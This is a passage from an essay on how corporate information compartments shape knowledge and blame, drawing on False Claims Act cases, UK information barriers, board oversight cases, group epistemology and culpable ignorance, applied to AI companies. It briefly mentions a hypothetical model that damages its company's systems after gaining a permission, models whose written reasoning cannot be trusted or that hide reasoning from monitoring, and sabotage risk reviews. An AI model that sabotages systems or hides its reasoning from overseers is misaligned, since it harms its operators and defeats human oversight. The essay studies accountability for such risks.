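The ruling still leaves companies at risk if they arrange not to find things out. The False Claims Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and Congress wrote that definition with "ostrich-like conduct" in large corporations in mind. The court said that a structure that kept a company from learning its claims were false may help to prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness. Because some employees knew about both the promise and the other clients, the jury could also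 have found SAIC liable on their individual knowledge alone. The court ordered a new trial because it couldn't tell which basis the jury had relied on.

The judges in Washington said the Boston case was different, partly because its proof of intent depended on the wrongful intent of particular employees. That doesn't fit the Boston jury instructions very well, because they let the jury convict on organizational indifference without identifying a guilty employee. The judges' other reason is more persuasive. The Boston court had adopted collective knowledge to stop companies from escaping liability by dividing information, and the False Claims Act already deals with that problem through its definition of "knowingly".

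The choice between the two approaches can move the date of a company's guilt by years. At General Motors, the engineers who knew by 2005 that the ignition switch slipped and the people who designed the airbags presumably had all the facts between them. If a court had combined what the two groups knew, GM would have counted as knowing about the defect about seven years before its staff connected the facts. The Justice Department's case concerned what GM did after particular employees had made the connection. Prosecutors don't need the doctrine when they can identify people who knew all the relevant facts.

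### When a bank may act as if it didn't know

A bank's corporate finance team may know that a client is about to buy another company while the bank's brokers advise the public on the target's shares. If the bank counted as knowing everything its staff knew, then when a broker told a customer to sell just before the takeover, the bank would be giving advice it knew was bad. But telling the broker would betray the corporate client and spread inside information.

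The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, deals with this in *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls* (2016), the part of its handbook on information barriers. A firm and its staff may keep information held in one part of the business from another part. Where a rule applies to a firm that "acts with knowledge", the firm doesn't count as having the knowledge if the barrier kept it from everyone involved in the transaction. The broker's advice can therefore be honest advice from the bank, even though colleagues across the barrier knew it was wrong. The same rule appears in a later edition, *Chinese walls* (2024).

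The protection covers only the handbook's rules on how firms conduct business and look after clients' assets. The firm must take reasonable steps to keep the barrier effective and monitor it adequately. A firm that lets its brokers overhear the finance team can't rely on a policy document that says they are separate. A firm that has kept to these rules has a defence against FCA enforcement, claims for damages and some charges of misleading the market.

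British firms generally can't escape responsibility for wrongdoing by showing that their leaders didn't know about it. In a case against Banque Havilland, the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Financial Conduct Authority's decisions, held that a firm must conduct all its business with integrity, including parts its "directing mind" doesn't know about. According to an article on Mondaq, the tribunal left room for an exception where the wrongdoer is a very junior employee. Another Mondaq article reports that the tribunal upheld the finding against the bank but cut the fine from £10 million to £4 million.

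### Why the two rules differ

The American doctrine and the British barrier rule reach opposite results because they apply to different kinds of duty. A reporting law is useless if a company can avoid reporting by making sure that nobody has all the facts. A law against conflicts of interest often requires a firm to keep facts apart, so punishing the firm for doing so would be unfair. In the Boston case, the people whom the law protected lost out because the bank did not use what it knew, whereas in the takeover example someone would lose out if the bank did use it.

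The barrier rule is also narrow, because it treats only the people carrying out a particular transaction as ignorant of the takeover, not the bank as a whole. The finance team must still handle the information properly, and some senior staff sit above the barrier and can see both sides.

The case of the three employees compares poorly with information barriers, although an AI company might argue that its compartments are such barriers and that it should have the same protection. Keeping the employees ignorant of each other's facts protects only a company that would rather not report. The tester's report may contain dangerous details and the customer may have a right to confidentiality, but neither is a reason to avoid telling a regulator that an unprotected model was in use.

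The comparison works better for an outside evaluator such as METR, which keeps its work for rival companies separate. If a METR researcher judges one company's model without using what a colleague knows about a competitor's secret design, she is in much the same position as the broker. Counting METR as having used the colleague's knowledge would give it a reason to break its promises of confidentiality. But the barrier rule gives no way to combine what two such researchers know about the same dangerous design.

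### What a board must be able to hear

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings information about the company's central risks to the board, even if nothing has gone wrong. This duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case. Delaware's Supreme Court strengthened it in 2019 in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a lawsuit by a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Contamination at Blue Bell in 2015 led to widespread recalls and was linked to three deaths, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

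The shareholder alleged that bad news reached managers but not the board. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) lists the allegations that the board had no committee on food safety, no procedure for staff to bring concerns to it and no regular schedule for discussing the subject. Managers had received reports of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in some plants, but board minutes recorded no discussion of them, according to the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. The directors argued that government inspectors already regulated the plants. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the court considered this irrelevant because following regulations doesn't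 show that a board has its own way of monitoring safety.

The court allowed the lawsuit to proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable. Its reasoning matters for compartments because the directors' ignorance counted against them. The question was whether they had tried to create a way for information about the listeria to reach them. The shareholder did not have to show that any director knew about the listeria, or that the company's employees knew about it collectively.

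Boeing's directors faced the same question after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Judge Morgan Zurn let most of the case proceed. According to The D&O Diary (2021), a blog about directors' liability, she concluded that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash, in October 2018, and ignored warning signs between the crashes. She dismissed the claims against the company's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. A settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million and a new board committee on safety.

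The money went to Boeing because directors owe this duty to the company, not to passengers. The judge acknowledged that this "may seem callous" (Feeley and Johnsson 2021). The duty protects the public only to the extent that a disaster would also cost the company money.

Five years later, Zurn dismissed a second lawsuit, and her reasons show how little the duty can require. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had removed four bolts without replacing them or recording the removal. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) describes a board that had discussed safety at every meeting and a safety committee that met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Directors had received reports of inexperienced workers, defective parts and poor record-keeping. Zurn found that these were general risks that managers were already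 addressing, not warnings that required the board to act. The reports also mentioned enforcement letters from the aviation regulator, but the shareholders had not shown that directors knew what the letters were about.

The ruling repeats an earlier court's remark that the duty "does not demand omniscience". It also distinguishes legal risk, which directors must take seriously, from business risk, which the law mostly leaves to their judgment. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), partners at the firm that defended Boeing's directors, note that the judge dismissed the claims "in full and with prejudice", so the shareholders cannot bring them again.

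A board that received no safety information from its company's most restricted projects would look much like Blue Bell's. Directors who approved such an arrangement might fit the court's description of a board "disabling themselves from being informed of risks or problems requiring their attention". But a board that received regular summaries from every project would look more like Boeing's in 2024, even if the summaries all happened to leave out the facts that mattered in combination. If no statute covered the danger, its directors could also say that the danger was a business risk. The duty can force a company to create a way for safety information to reach the board, but it does little to ensure that anyone combines the relevant facts before they get there.

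### Whether a group can know what no member knows

The Boston judge told the jury that the bank was "deemed" to know what its employees collectively knew, which leaves open whether the bank actually knew it. Philosophers who study group knowledge disagree about similar cases.

Alexander Bird, a philosopher of science, argued in *Social Knowing* (2010) that a group can know something that no member knows. In his example, Dr. N. publishes a discovery in a scientific journal. A few years later he has died, and the few others who read the paper have died or forgotten it. Then Professor O. finds the paper through an index, uses the discovery in her own work and makes it widely known. Bird thinks that science knew the result throughout, even when nobody remembered it, because scientists who needed it could find it.

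He defends this by comparing groups with individual people. Someone's senses and reasoning produce beliefs, generally accurate ones, and the beliefs guide what the person does. A group can know things in a similar way if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces outputs that state something, such as published papers.
2. It has procedures, such as peer review, whose purpose is to make those outputs true.
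3. It uses the outputs to guide its actions or further inquiry.

Jennifer Lackey rejects this view in *Socially Extended Knowledge* (2014) and *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021). She argues that knowledge normally guides action. People who know that a bridge is unsafe have a good reason to close it, and others can criticize them if they don't. If no member of a group knows something, the group can't act on it, so its supposed knowledge doesn't guide action in this way. She also argues that being able to look something up isn't the same as knowing it. Having a phone book on your desk doesn't mean you know every number in it, and on her view the scientists in Bird's example were only in a position to know Dr. N.'s result. Companies can also be held responsible without collective knowledge, since a company can be at fault because it should have known.

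Lackey's objection about action is weaker against a group whose parts are connected. In an example philosophers often discuss, sailors on a ship take bearings on different landmarks and instruments combine the bearings to set the course, so no sailor knows the ship's position. The ship reaches port reliably because of the bearings, and it seems reasonable to say that the crew and its instruments together know where the ship is. Her objection is much stronger when nothing connects the facts, because then they don't guide anyone's actions.

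### A company that can't combine its facts

The table applies both accounts to the company with the unreported model.

| What happens to the three facts | Bird | Lackey |
|---|---|---|
| They stay in separate compartments, and nobody can combine them | The company doesn't know | The company doesn't know |
| They are all in an archive that staff can search, but nobody has connected them | Probably doesn't know, since no procedure has produced the conclusion | Doesn't know, but perhaps should have |
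| Software combines them and files the report before anyone reads it | Knows | Doesn't know |
| Someone with access to all three works out that a report is due | Knows, if her conclusion can guide what the company does | Knows, if she has authority over the matter |

Bird's account is the more generous of the two, but even on his view a company doesn't know a conclusion if its compartments make it impossible to combine the facts behind it. The company never reaches the conclusion, has no procedure for checking it and can't use it. Dr. N.'s paper was in a library with an index, whereas the three facts are in separate places with no index that covers them all. The same reasoning suggests that Anthropic didn't know in April 2026 that its models had attacked real organizations, although the transcripts contained the evidence. If nobody has searched a log, no procedure for finding the truth has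 yet drawn a conclusion from it.

Under the Boston instruction, the company in the first row would still count as knowing, so the instruction is hard to defend as a description of what companies know. It makes more sense as a rule about who should bear the consequences when a company's own divisions keep its employees from understanding what they are doing. The Washington court's approach is closer to Lackey's, because it depends on whether the company is at fault for its ignorance. But "should have known" usually describes ordinary carelessness, and the court held that carelessness is not enough for fraud.

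Arguing that a company should have known is also harder if combining the facts was impossible. None of the three employees could have discovered during the 15 days that a report was due, however conscientious they were. Any fault must lie in earlier decisions about who could see what.

Lackey's work has another consequence for such a company that may matter more in practice. On her account, a group justifiably believes something only if enough of the members with authority over the matter justifiably believe it, and only if the belief would survive full disclosure and rational discussion of the relevant evidence that members hold. The scattered facts can therefore leave the company unjustified in believing that it has nothing to report, even though they don't amount to knowledge that it does. Likewise, the board that received three reports of "no concern" while the combined evidence put the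 risk of a flaw at 69% had no right to claim that it knew its model was safe, even though it didn't know the model was dangerous.

Lackey allows the duties of a group's members to limit what evidence they must disclose to one another. A company might therefore argue that its need-to-know rules set those limits, so evidence in other compartments doesn't count toward whether its beliefs are justified. But if a secrecy rule could set those limits, any company could make its confidence justified by forbidding its staff to discuss their doubts.

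## Who is to blame for what compartments keep hidden

Suppose the model in the opening example uses its new permission to damage the company's systems, and an investigator asks the tester why she closed her case. She says she did not know about the new training method and was not allowed to know. Most people would accept this excuse. But the manager who kept the method secret can say that nobody told him about her case, and the directors can say that nobody told them about the method or the case. If all these excuses are valid, the company has done serious harm and nobody is to blame for it.

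In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called a similar difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organization as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to ask what each person caused and how voluntarily they acted. Compartments make his approach harder to apply, because someone who contributes to a harm may lack the facts that would have led them to choose differently.

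The sociologists Knight and Goldstein ran a survey experiment with invented cases of corporate wrongdoing. When the structure behind the wrongdoing was more fragmented, people blamed the main company less and were less sure who was responsible. They did not make up for this by blaming the other entities more, so total blame fell. This suggests that being hard to understand can protect an organization's reputation, though the result may not carry over to compartments inside a single company.

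### The excuse, premise by premise

Spelled out in full, the tester's excuse is an argument:

1. She did not know about the danger.
2. A rule kept her from finding out.
3. She had no part in making the rule or keeping it in place.
4. People are not to blame for harm they cause through ignorance they could not have avoided.
5. So she is not to blame for the harm.

People who give this excuse usually state only the first two premises.

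Not knowing about a specific danger may not excuse someone from blame. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) discusses a case in which John presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks her arm. Some philosophers think John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed that she might break it. Others think it is enough if he believed that someone might get hurt. On the second view, an executive who knows that nobody is checking a risky model properly knows enough to be at fault, even if he has never heard of the flaw that caused the accident.

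Some people also know enough to avoid learning more. Simon (2004), in *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity*, gives an example from Watergate. When the treasurer of President Nixon's re-election committee asked why Gordon Liddy, who was planning the burglary, wanted $83,000, finance chairman Maurice Stans replied, "I do not want to know and you do not want to know."

If someone says a rule prevented them from finding out, that claim needs checking too, because the rule may forbid less than they suggest. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, argue that people can be responsible for what they could have learned under reasonable conditions, not only for what they knew. The tester couldn't have asked about a training method she had never heard of, but she could have asked whether anyone knew of a reason to distrust the model's written reasoning. Secrecy rules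 wouldn't normally forbid that question. Whether she was at fault for not asking depends on whether her job included such checks and whether anyone would have had to answer.

Unavoidable ignorance is an excuse, but somebody could often have prevented the ignorance. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier act that leaves a person ignorant a "benighting act". Goodrich's *In Defense of Moderation* (2023) adapts one of her examples. Anne, a lifeguard, slips out of a training session for a cigarette, knowing that she might miss something important. She misses the part about resuscitating infants. Later she pulls a drowning infant from a pool and uses the adult method, and the infant dies.

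Everyone in this debate agrees that Anne was at fault for leaving the session, but they disagree about whether she is also to blame for the death. "Liberals" say she isn't, because she was doing her best to save the infant. "Conservatives" say she is fully to blame, and "moderates" say she is partly to blame. Goodrich defends the moderate view. He holds that anyone who acts wrongly is culpable unless they have an excuse. Smith once thought the conservative and moderate views could be defended by accepting that luck affects how much blame a person deserves, but she now believes no argument supports them.

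Anne both caused her ignorance and later acted on it, but compartments split those roles between different people. Suppose Anne had stayed to the end, but the training company had left out the method for infants to keep it from competitors. She would have been unable to save the infant, and the company would have been at fault.

Hormio's *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting* extends Smith's account of culpable ignorance to organizations. In one example, a saleswoman assures a retailer that her company's toasters are sound. The wiring is loose, but the information is too scattered within the company to have reached her. She hasn't lied, and there may be no single colleague who caused her ignorance. If several people's acts together caused it, the blame belongs to the company.

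Under need-to-know rules, whoever sets up a compartment performs the benighting act, the earlier act that causes later ignorance, for the people outside it. That doesn't make the act wrong, since a company has good reasons to keep most of its staff from knowing most of its secrets. Smith's account assigns blame only if the later harm was among the known risks of the earlier act. The tester can use the rule to excuse her ignorance because she had no part in making it, but the manager who made it can't.

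A manager can also be right to keep people ignorant and still be at fault for the harm that follows. *Culpable Ignorance and Causal Deviance* (2025) argues that blame for harm done in ignorance doesn't always depend on blame for the ignorance. For example, a manager may have a good reason to keep the training method from the testers, but may be at fault for letting them sign off on the model when he could foresee that their check depended on knowing it.

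### The worker inside a compartment

It is fair to ask the tester to pass on what she found and to say what she didn't have access to. She can write "I found an innocent explanation in the model's written reasoning, and I have no information about how this version was trained" instead of "case closed". This adds only a clause, and readers learn which fact to look for.

She can also refuse to take responsibility for safety unless she gets the information, as Los Alamos threatened to do at Oak Ridge. She can still run every test she is given while declining to certify that the model is safe.

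The refusal helps only if someone has to respond to it, as the colonel at Oak Ridge did. If a company lets each of its testers write a disclaimer and then releases the model, the disclaimers protect the testers without making the public safer. A worker who sees her warnings ignored has a stronger reason to take them to someone higher up.

It is harder to say how much the tester should risk, because Feynman had Oppenheimer behind him and she may have nobody. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October told The Wall Street Journal they never received a written explanation of what information they had supposedly mishandled. OpenAI says it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, but a company can't fairly blame its staff for staying quiet if it leaves them unsure which rule their colleagues broke.

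Secrecy can also wrong workers, who can't decide whether to contribute to something if they don't know what it is. Hormio imagines a ring of three spies in which one knows the target, another knows the method, and a third, Shea, knows only the time and place. Shea might have refused to take part if she had known the rest, and perhaps that is why nobody told her. Something similar happened at Google, where many employees were surprised to learn about Project Maven, the company's AI work for the Pentagon, and thousands signed an open letter against it.

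If the tester did everything she reasonably could, she isn't to blame, but she may still owe something. Christopher Kutz, whom Hormio discusses, describes letting his cat out and accidentally letting in a wasp that stings his guest. He has done nothing wrong, but he should still say he is sorry and comfort the guest. The tester similarly owes investigators a full account of what she saw.

### The manager who draws the boundary

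The manager decides who will not know, so he should be able to justify that decision. Hormio suggests asking whether the reasons for secrecy would satisfy objective outsiders. A reason that justifies excluding the sales staff may not justify excluding the testers, as in the earlier example of the secret training method.

It is fair to ask whoever restricts a piece of information to first find out which safety checks depend on it. That person then has to give the people who run those checks access, give them a summary good enough for their purpose, or stop relying on their results. Security might justify any of these choices, but it can't justify keeping a method from the testers while telling the board that they have tested the model.

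A manager doesn't need bad motives to be at fault. Hormio argues that fragmented information can lead people to do wrong even if nobody in the organization meant any harm. The organization may not be to blame the first time. But once it has learned that its structure hides dangers, it has a duty to repair the structure, and it is to blame if it doesn't try. The same goes for a manager who learns from an incident that the testers lacked a crucial fact and leaves the compartments unchanged.

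If an employee only enforces an access list that the security office wrote, much of the blame for what it keeps hidden belongs to the people who wrote it. The employee is still responsible for telling them if he sees that the list leaves out someone who needs the information.

Software may also enforce the boundary. In another version of the toaster story, an algorithm chooses the supplier, receives a report of problems at the factory and calculates that the risk is acceptable. Hormio points out that somebody at the company decided what counted as acceptable. Likewise, when an access system automatically denies a tester's request, the person who approved its rules drew the boundary, even if he never saw the request.

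### The executive who receives summaries

Directors can't read everything, and need-to-know rules may give them a good reason not to try, so they inevitably won't know many details. But it is fair to ask them how the summaries they receive were written.

Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, shows how little a board can learn from reviews that look adequate on paper. Its directors waived the company's ethics code so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could profit from partnerships that did business with it. As conditions, they required the chief accounting and risk officers to approve each deal and several board committees to review the deals every year. According to Simon, both officers worked under Fastow. The directors greatly overestimated how closely the two officers checked the deals and wrongly believed that the chief executive was also approving them. The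 annual reviews consisted only of brief presentations. Nobody on the board or in senior management asked Fastow how much he was earning from the partnerships until October 2001, after the press had taken an interest.

People withheld important information from the Enron board, so its ignorance wasn't entirely its own fault. But the directors needed no secret information to ask whom the reviewing officers reported to, or how much Fastow was making. Likewise, the directors of an AI company don't need to know a model's design to ask who wrote a safety summary, what that person was not allowed to see, and whether anyone who had seen all the evidence agreed with the summary.

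Executives should also be wary of investigations with narrow limits. After an Enron employee complained of improper accounting, the company asked its usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to investigate. The firm decided not to question the accountants' judgments. It interviewed ten people, most of them senior, and relied on documents to conclude that the board's reviews had taken place. A later board committee found that the scope of the investigation had largely determined its result. Executives who exclude the most sensitive projects from a review can't cite it as evidence that those projects are safe.

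Another reason executives are more to blame than the tester is that they can usually change the rule that keeps them ignorant. An executive who says "the compartments prevented me from knowing" either approved those compartments or could have ended them.

### A test for responsibility laundering

Rubel and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for a way of avoiding questions about one's own decisions. In their example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject but doesn't want to face the anger of its supporters. She has the authority to do it herself. Instead she appoints a committee of people who she knows will vote to abolish it, and when colleagues complain, she says that the committee decided. By their definition, someone launders their agency if all five of these conditions hold:

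1. They are morally responsible for some matter.
2. They give another person, group or process a part in causing what happens.
3. They present it as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how much they themselves caused.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for what happened.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the chair sets up the committee because she believes departments should govern themselves, she owes her colleagues an explanation and can give them her real reason.

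The authors apply the definition to the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber encourages drivers to keep working by reminding them of their earnings goals, and it has openly explained why. The authors don't regard this as laundering, but they object when Uber urges drivers to work at times when it expects prices to surge. The company's co-founder said that "the market" sets the price, although Uber had designed the system that defines a surge and pays drivers more during one. A company could use its secrecy rules in the same way. It could say that "security decided who could know," as if this were a fact about the world, when a particular manager may have made the decision.

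Responsibility laundering is closely related, but the people in control point to ignorance instead of to a committee or a market. It may be their own ignorance or someone else's. Four questions help to identify it:

- Does the security reason cover the information that people withheld?
- Was anyone able to assemble the whole picture?
- Did those who drew the boundary gain from the ignorance, whether it was theirs or other people's?
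- Did anyone later use the ignorance as a defence?

There is good evidence of laundering if security doesn't explain the restriction, the people who drew the boundary gained from it, and they or their organization later used the resulting ignorance to avoid blame. Anyone who could have assembled the whole picture must explain what they did with that ability. If nobody could, the people who approved the arrangement must explain why they accepted it.

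| Case | Does security cover it? | Could anyone assemble the whole? | Did the boundary-drawers gain? | Ignorance as a defence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Barely; the hazard of slow neutrons gave away little | Groves had the access, but a visiting physicist noticed the danger | No clear gain; an accident would have hurt the Army too | No | Dangerous secrecy, but not laundering. Contested: how much the staff already knew |
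| General Motors | No security reason | Yes, a committee could have; from 2012 some staff had both facts | Nobody drew the first boundary; later, staff delayed a recall | Contested: GM blamed silos, and critics called its report a whitewash | A silo, then concealment. Laundering by senior managers is contested |
| Theranos | At most the details of the modified machines (contested) | Holmes and Balwani, by a former employee's account | Yes; people who might have objected knew too little | Partly; Holmes pointed to what others knew | The strongest case of the five |
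| Dragonfly | Not for the privacy reviewers, since hundreds of people already knew | The head of the China project; less clear for top executives | Contested: the project avoided scrutiny, but Google denies sidelining anyone | Partly; a co-founder said he hadn't known | Probably concealment. Laundering is unproven |
| OpenAI's architecture | Contested: the design is a real secret, but cleared evaluators might have seen it | Probably some research leaders; no outsider is known to have done so | Contested | No | Not laundering on present evidence |

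Holmes's defence was unusual because she relied on what other people supposedly knew. If the former employee's account of Theranos's rules is right, she was shifting blame to people she had kept from seeing the whole picture.

Blame at General Motors depends on who knew about the danger. The staff who kept the investigation outside the regular recall process after spring 2012 already knew, so they can't plead ignorance. The company's chief executive blamed silos, which may be a fair description of the earlier years. But senior managers would be evading blame if they used silos as an excuse not to explain why they had built or tolerated a company in which nobody connected the facts. The evidence doesn't settle whether they did.

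Google co-founder Sergey Brin said he hadn't known about Project Dragonfly, and he isn't known to have decided who would be told about it. His ignorance is therefore better evidence against the people who made that decision than against him.

Nobody has yet shown that the secrecy about OpenAI's architecture caused harm, and OpenAI hasn't claimed ignorance of anything. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni's belief that the company fired the three researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". OpenAI denies this. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders agreed that keeping advanced models open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, "including from OpenAI". If a model that hides its reasoning caused harm, the company therefore could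 not claim that it had never considered the danger.

### Objections to the test

Rubel and colleagues argue that a company can be guilty of laundering without meaning to escape blame, even though money launderers know what they are doing. Their example is Facebook. In 2017, ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target people in a category called "Jew hater". An executive said that the company had "never intended or anticipated" such a use. They accept that this was probably true but still call Facebook's conduct laundering, because the company had built the system and saved money by not having staff check the categories, and pointing to the algorithm drew attention away from those decisions. They reach the same conclusion whether Facebook knew about the problem or was merely careless.

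People can rightly demand an explanation without first proving a plot. But calling it "laundering" is an accusation, and a manager who never thought about the testers deserves less condemnation than one who excluded them to avoid bad news. Asking who gained provides evidence of a motive, but not proof. If the motive is unclear, it is fairer to say that the excuse fails than that someone set out to create it.

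The defence that nobody could have foreseen the harm is stronger, because nobody is to blame for failing to act on a danger that was beyond anyone's knowledge at the time. But when compartments hide a danger, somebody in the organization usually has each piece of it. Hormio, borrowing a classification from the management scholar Joanne Roberts, distinguishes things nobody could anticipate from things an organization could find out with effort. The danger at Oak Ridge was of the second kind, because Los Alamos already understood slow neutrons when the Army decided that the site was safe.

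The philosopher Michael Zimmerman makes a stricter version of the objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he holds that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for being ignorant. That requires an earlier act that they knew was wrong and knew might leave them ignorant. If they didn't know this, blame requires a still earlier act, and so on. A manager who never thought about safety when he drew up his access list would escape blame unless the investigator could find a moment when he knowingly chose not to think about it.

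It is more reasonable to judge a manager by what he could have been expected to foresee in his job than to blame him only for risks that occurred to him. The second, stricter view would let people avoid blame by not thinking about what they do. Its critics give the example of a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food. Most people would blame the babysitter, even though the allergy never came to mind. Even on the strict view, once a tester has warned the manager in writing that her checks may depend on information she lacks, he can no longer say that the possibility never occurred to him.

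After an accident, an investigator can pick out the one restriction that hid the crucial fact, and approving it will look reckless given the harm that followed. The manager who approved it saw it as one of many. Suppose a company has 1,000 restrictions, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of hiding something that leads to a serious accident. A manager who approves one of them takes a small risk, perhaps a reasonable one, but the probability that at least one restriction leads to an accident is 63%. The executive who approved the whole system without appointing anyone to look for risks across compartments took a much larger risk.

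An investigator can reduce the effect of hindsight by relying on reasons recorded at the time and by asking the same questions about some restrictions that did no harm. If those restrictions look just as bad, the fault probably lies more with the company's general practice than with the unlucky manager. On the liberal view in Smith's account, two managers who make the same reckless decision are equally to blame, even if only one of them has an accident. A company can therefore criticize a restriction as soon as someone imposes it, without waiting to see what it hides.

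Naming one person as responsible for a model's total risk would make excuses harder, but it could also give everyone else a scapegoat. Critics said the engineer who approved General Motors' faulty switch became a scapegoat in the company's inquiry. He deserved much of the blame he received, but he didn't decide how the company investigated crashes and wasn't responsible for the delay in reporting the defect.

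On Rubel and colleagues' account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had a duty, helped cause the outcome, and had the capacity to act responsibly, which includes access to the relevant information. Giving someone a title creates only the duty. She also needs to see the restricted evidence, and she can't be said to have caused a release she had no power to stop. If she has both the evidence and the power and approves a dangerous model anyway, she deserves blame. If the company denies her either, the blame falls mainly on the executives who gave her the title.

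Blaming her does not have to reduce the blame on anyone else. The manager is still responsible for withholding the training method from her, and the executives for the system they approved.

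## How to keep secrets and keep someone answerable for the whole risk

Nobody can answer for a model's total risk without seeing the restricted evidence, but anyone who sees a secret might leak it. A company therefore has to decide how many people may see evidence from all its compartments. A rough calculation suggests that giving a few people this access adds little risk of a leak, while giving it to everyone adds a lot.

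### What each extra reader costs

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year among n people is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 5% with 10 people, 39% with 100 and over 99% with 1,000. Adding three people to a group of 100 raises the chance by less than one percentage point.

Now suppose a company has ten secret projects with 20 people on each, and that anyone who leaks gives away everything they know.

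| Arrangement | People who know each secret | Yearly chance that a given secret leaks | Secrets lost per year, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict compartments | 20 | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| Compartments plus three integrators | 23 | 10.9% | 1.1 |
| Everything open to all 200 | 200 | 63% | 6.3 |

The company loses about one extra secret every seven years with integrators, compared with more than five extra secrets every year if it opens everything. But each year there is also a 1.5% chance that an integrator gives away all ten secrets at once, which nobody could do under strict compartments.

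The 0.5% leak rate is an illustration, because companies don't publish how often their staff leak. Integrators are probably riskier than average, because spies would target them first, as the recorder in OpenAI's conference room suggests. If each integrator had a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of losing a given secret would be 22% and the chance of losing all ten at once would be 14%. Thirty integrators at the ordinary rate would also create about a 14% chance of losing all ten. A company therefore does best with a few integrators whom it vets and monitors closely.

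The calculation also treats leaks as individual decisions, but a hacker who breaks into a shared archive can take whatever is in it, however loyal the staff are.

The United States tried much wider sharing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA had known since early 2000 that one future hijacker held an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't have them put on a watch list until August 2001. In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks urged the intelligence agencies to replace their need-to-know culture with one of sharing. The State Department made its diplomatic cables available on a military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of the cables, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports, and gave them to WikiLeaks.

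Manning's work on Iraq can't have required many cables from embassies around the world. Even if only one user in 100,000 leaked each year, a network with 500,000 users would have a 99% chance of a leak in any given year. After Manning's leak, the State Department took its cable database off the network. The case is a reason not to give everyone access in the hope that somebody will connect the facts, but a much weaker reason not to give access to a few people whose job is to connect them.

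### Integrators

Banks already employ integrators in their control rooms. The British rule on information barriers lets a bank keep its brokers from learning what its deal teams know, but control room staff can see both sides. When a deal team learns that a client plans a takeover, it tells the control room, which puts the target on a confidential watch list. The control room then monitors the bank's trading in the target's shares and reads any research on the target before publication. If a broker has to be told about the takeover, the control room records when he is told, and he stops dealing in the shares until the news is public. The bank usually doesn't ban all trading in the shares at this stage, because traders would infer from a ban that something was happening.

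A control room fails if its staff don't check everywhere. In 2006 Morgan Stanley paid $10 million to settle the US securities regulator's findings that the bank had failed for years to check trading in a huge number of accounts. Anthropic's missing classifiers involved a similar mistake, because the staff who assessed risk had left the feedback platforms off their list.

The US Defense Department runs special access programs, which restrict information more tightly than ordinary classification does. Managers of one program may know nothing about another, but a committee of senior officials reviews all of the programs. The law also requires the defense secretary to report on the programs to Congress every year and to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before starting a new one. For the most sensitive programs, the secretary may inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each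 defense committee. A few legislators therefore still know about these programs, but they can't examine much without their usual staff.

These officials depend on what program staff tell them. In April 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney presented the A-12, a secret Navy attack aircraft, to Congress as a sound program. Within weeks its contractors admitted that it was badly late and over budget. A Navy inquiry found that people below Cheney had known about the problems, and he cancelled the aircraft in January 1991. He was entitled to see the evidence, but the people preparing his reports had reasons to be optimistic. An integrator at an AI company therefore needs access to the original test results as well as the summaries.

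Some AI companies have reviewers who do this. When Anthropic wrote its first sabotage risk report, its Alignment Stress-Testing Team drafted an internal review. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both documents unredacted and asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. An early draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. But a reviewer of one report sees only the risks its writers chose to discuss, and this report covered sabotage by a model, not misuse by outsiders.

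Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say it is an abstraction error to judge a whole company's risk from one part, such as a single model. They want auditors to examine how the company makes decisions, protects information and uses its models internally. To limit leaks, a company could show its most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board and executives would receive the full report even if the public saw a redacted one, which would make it harder for directors to claim they had not been told about a risk.

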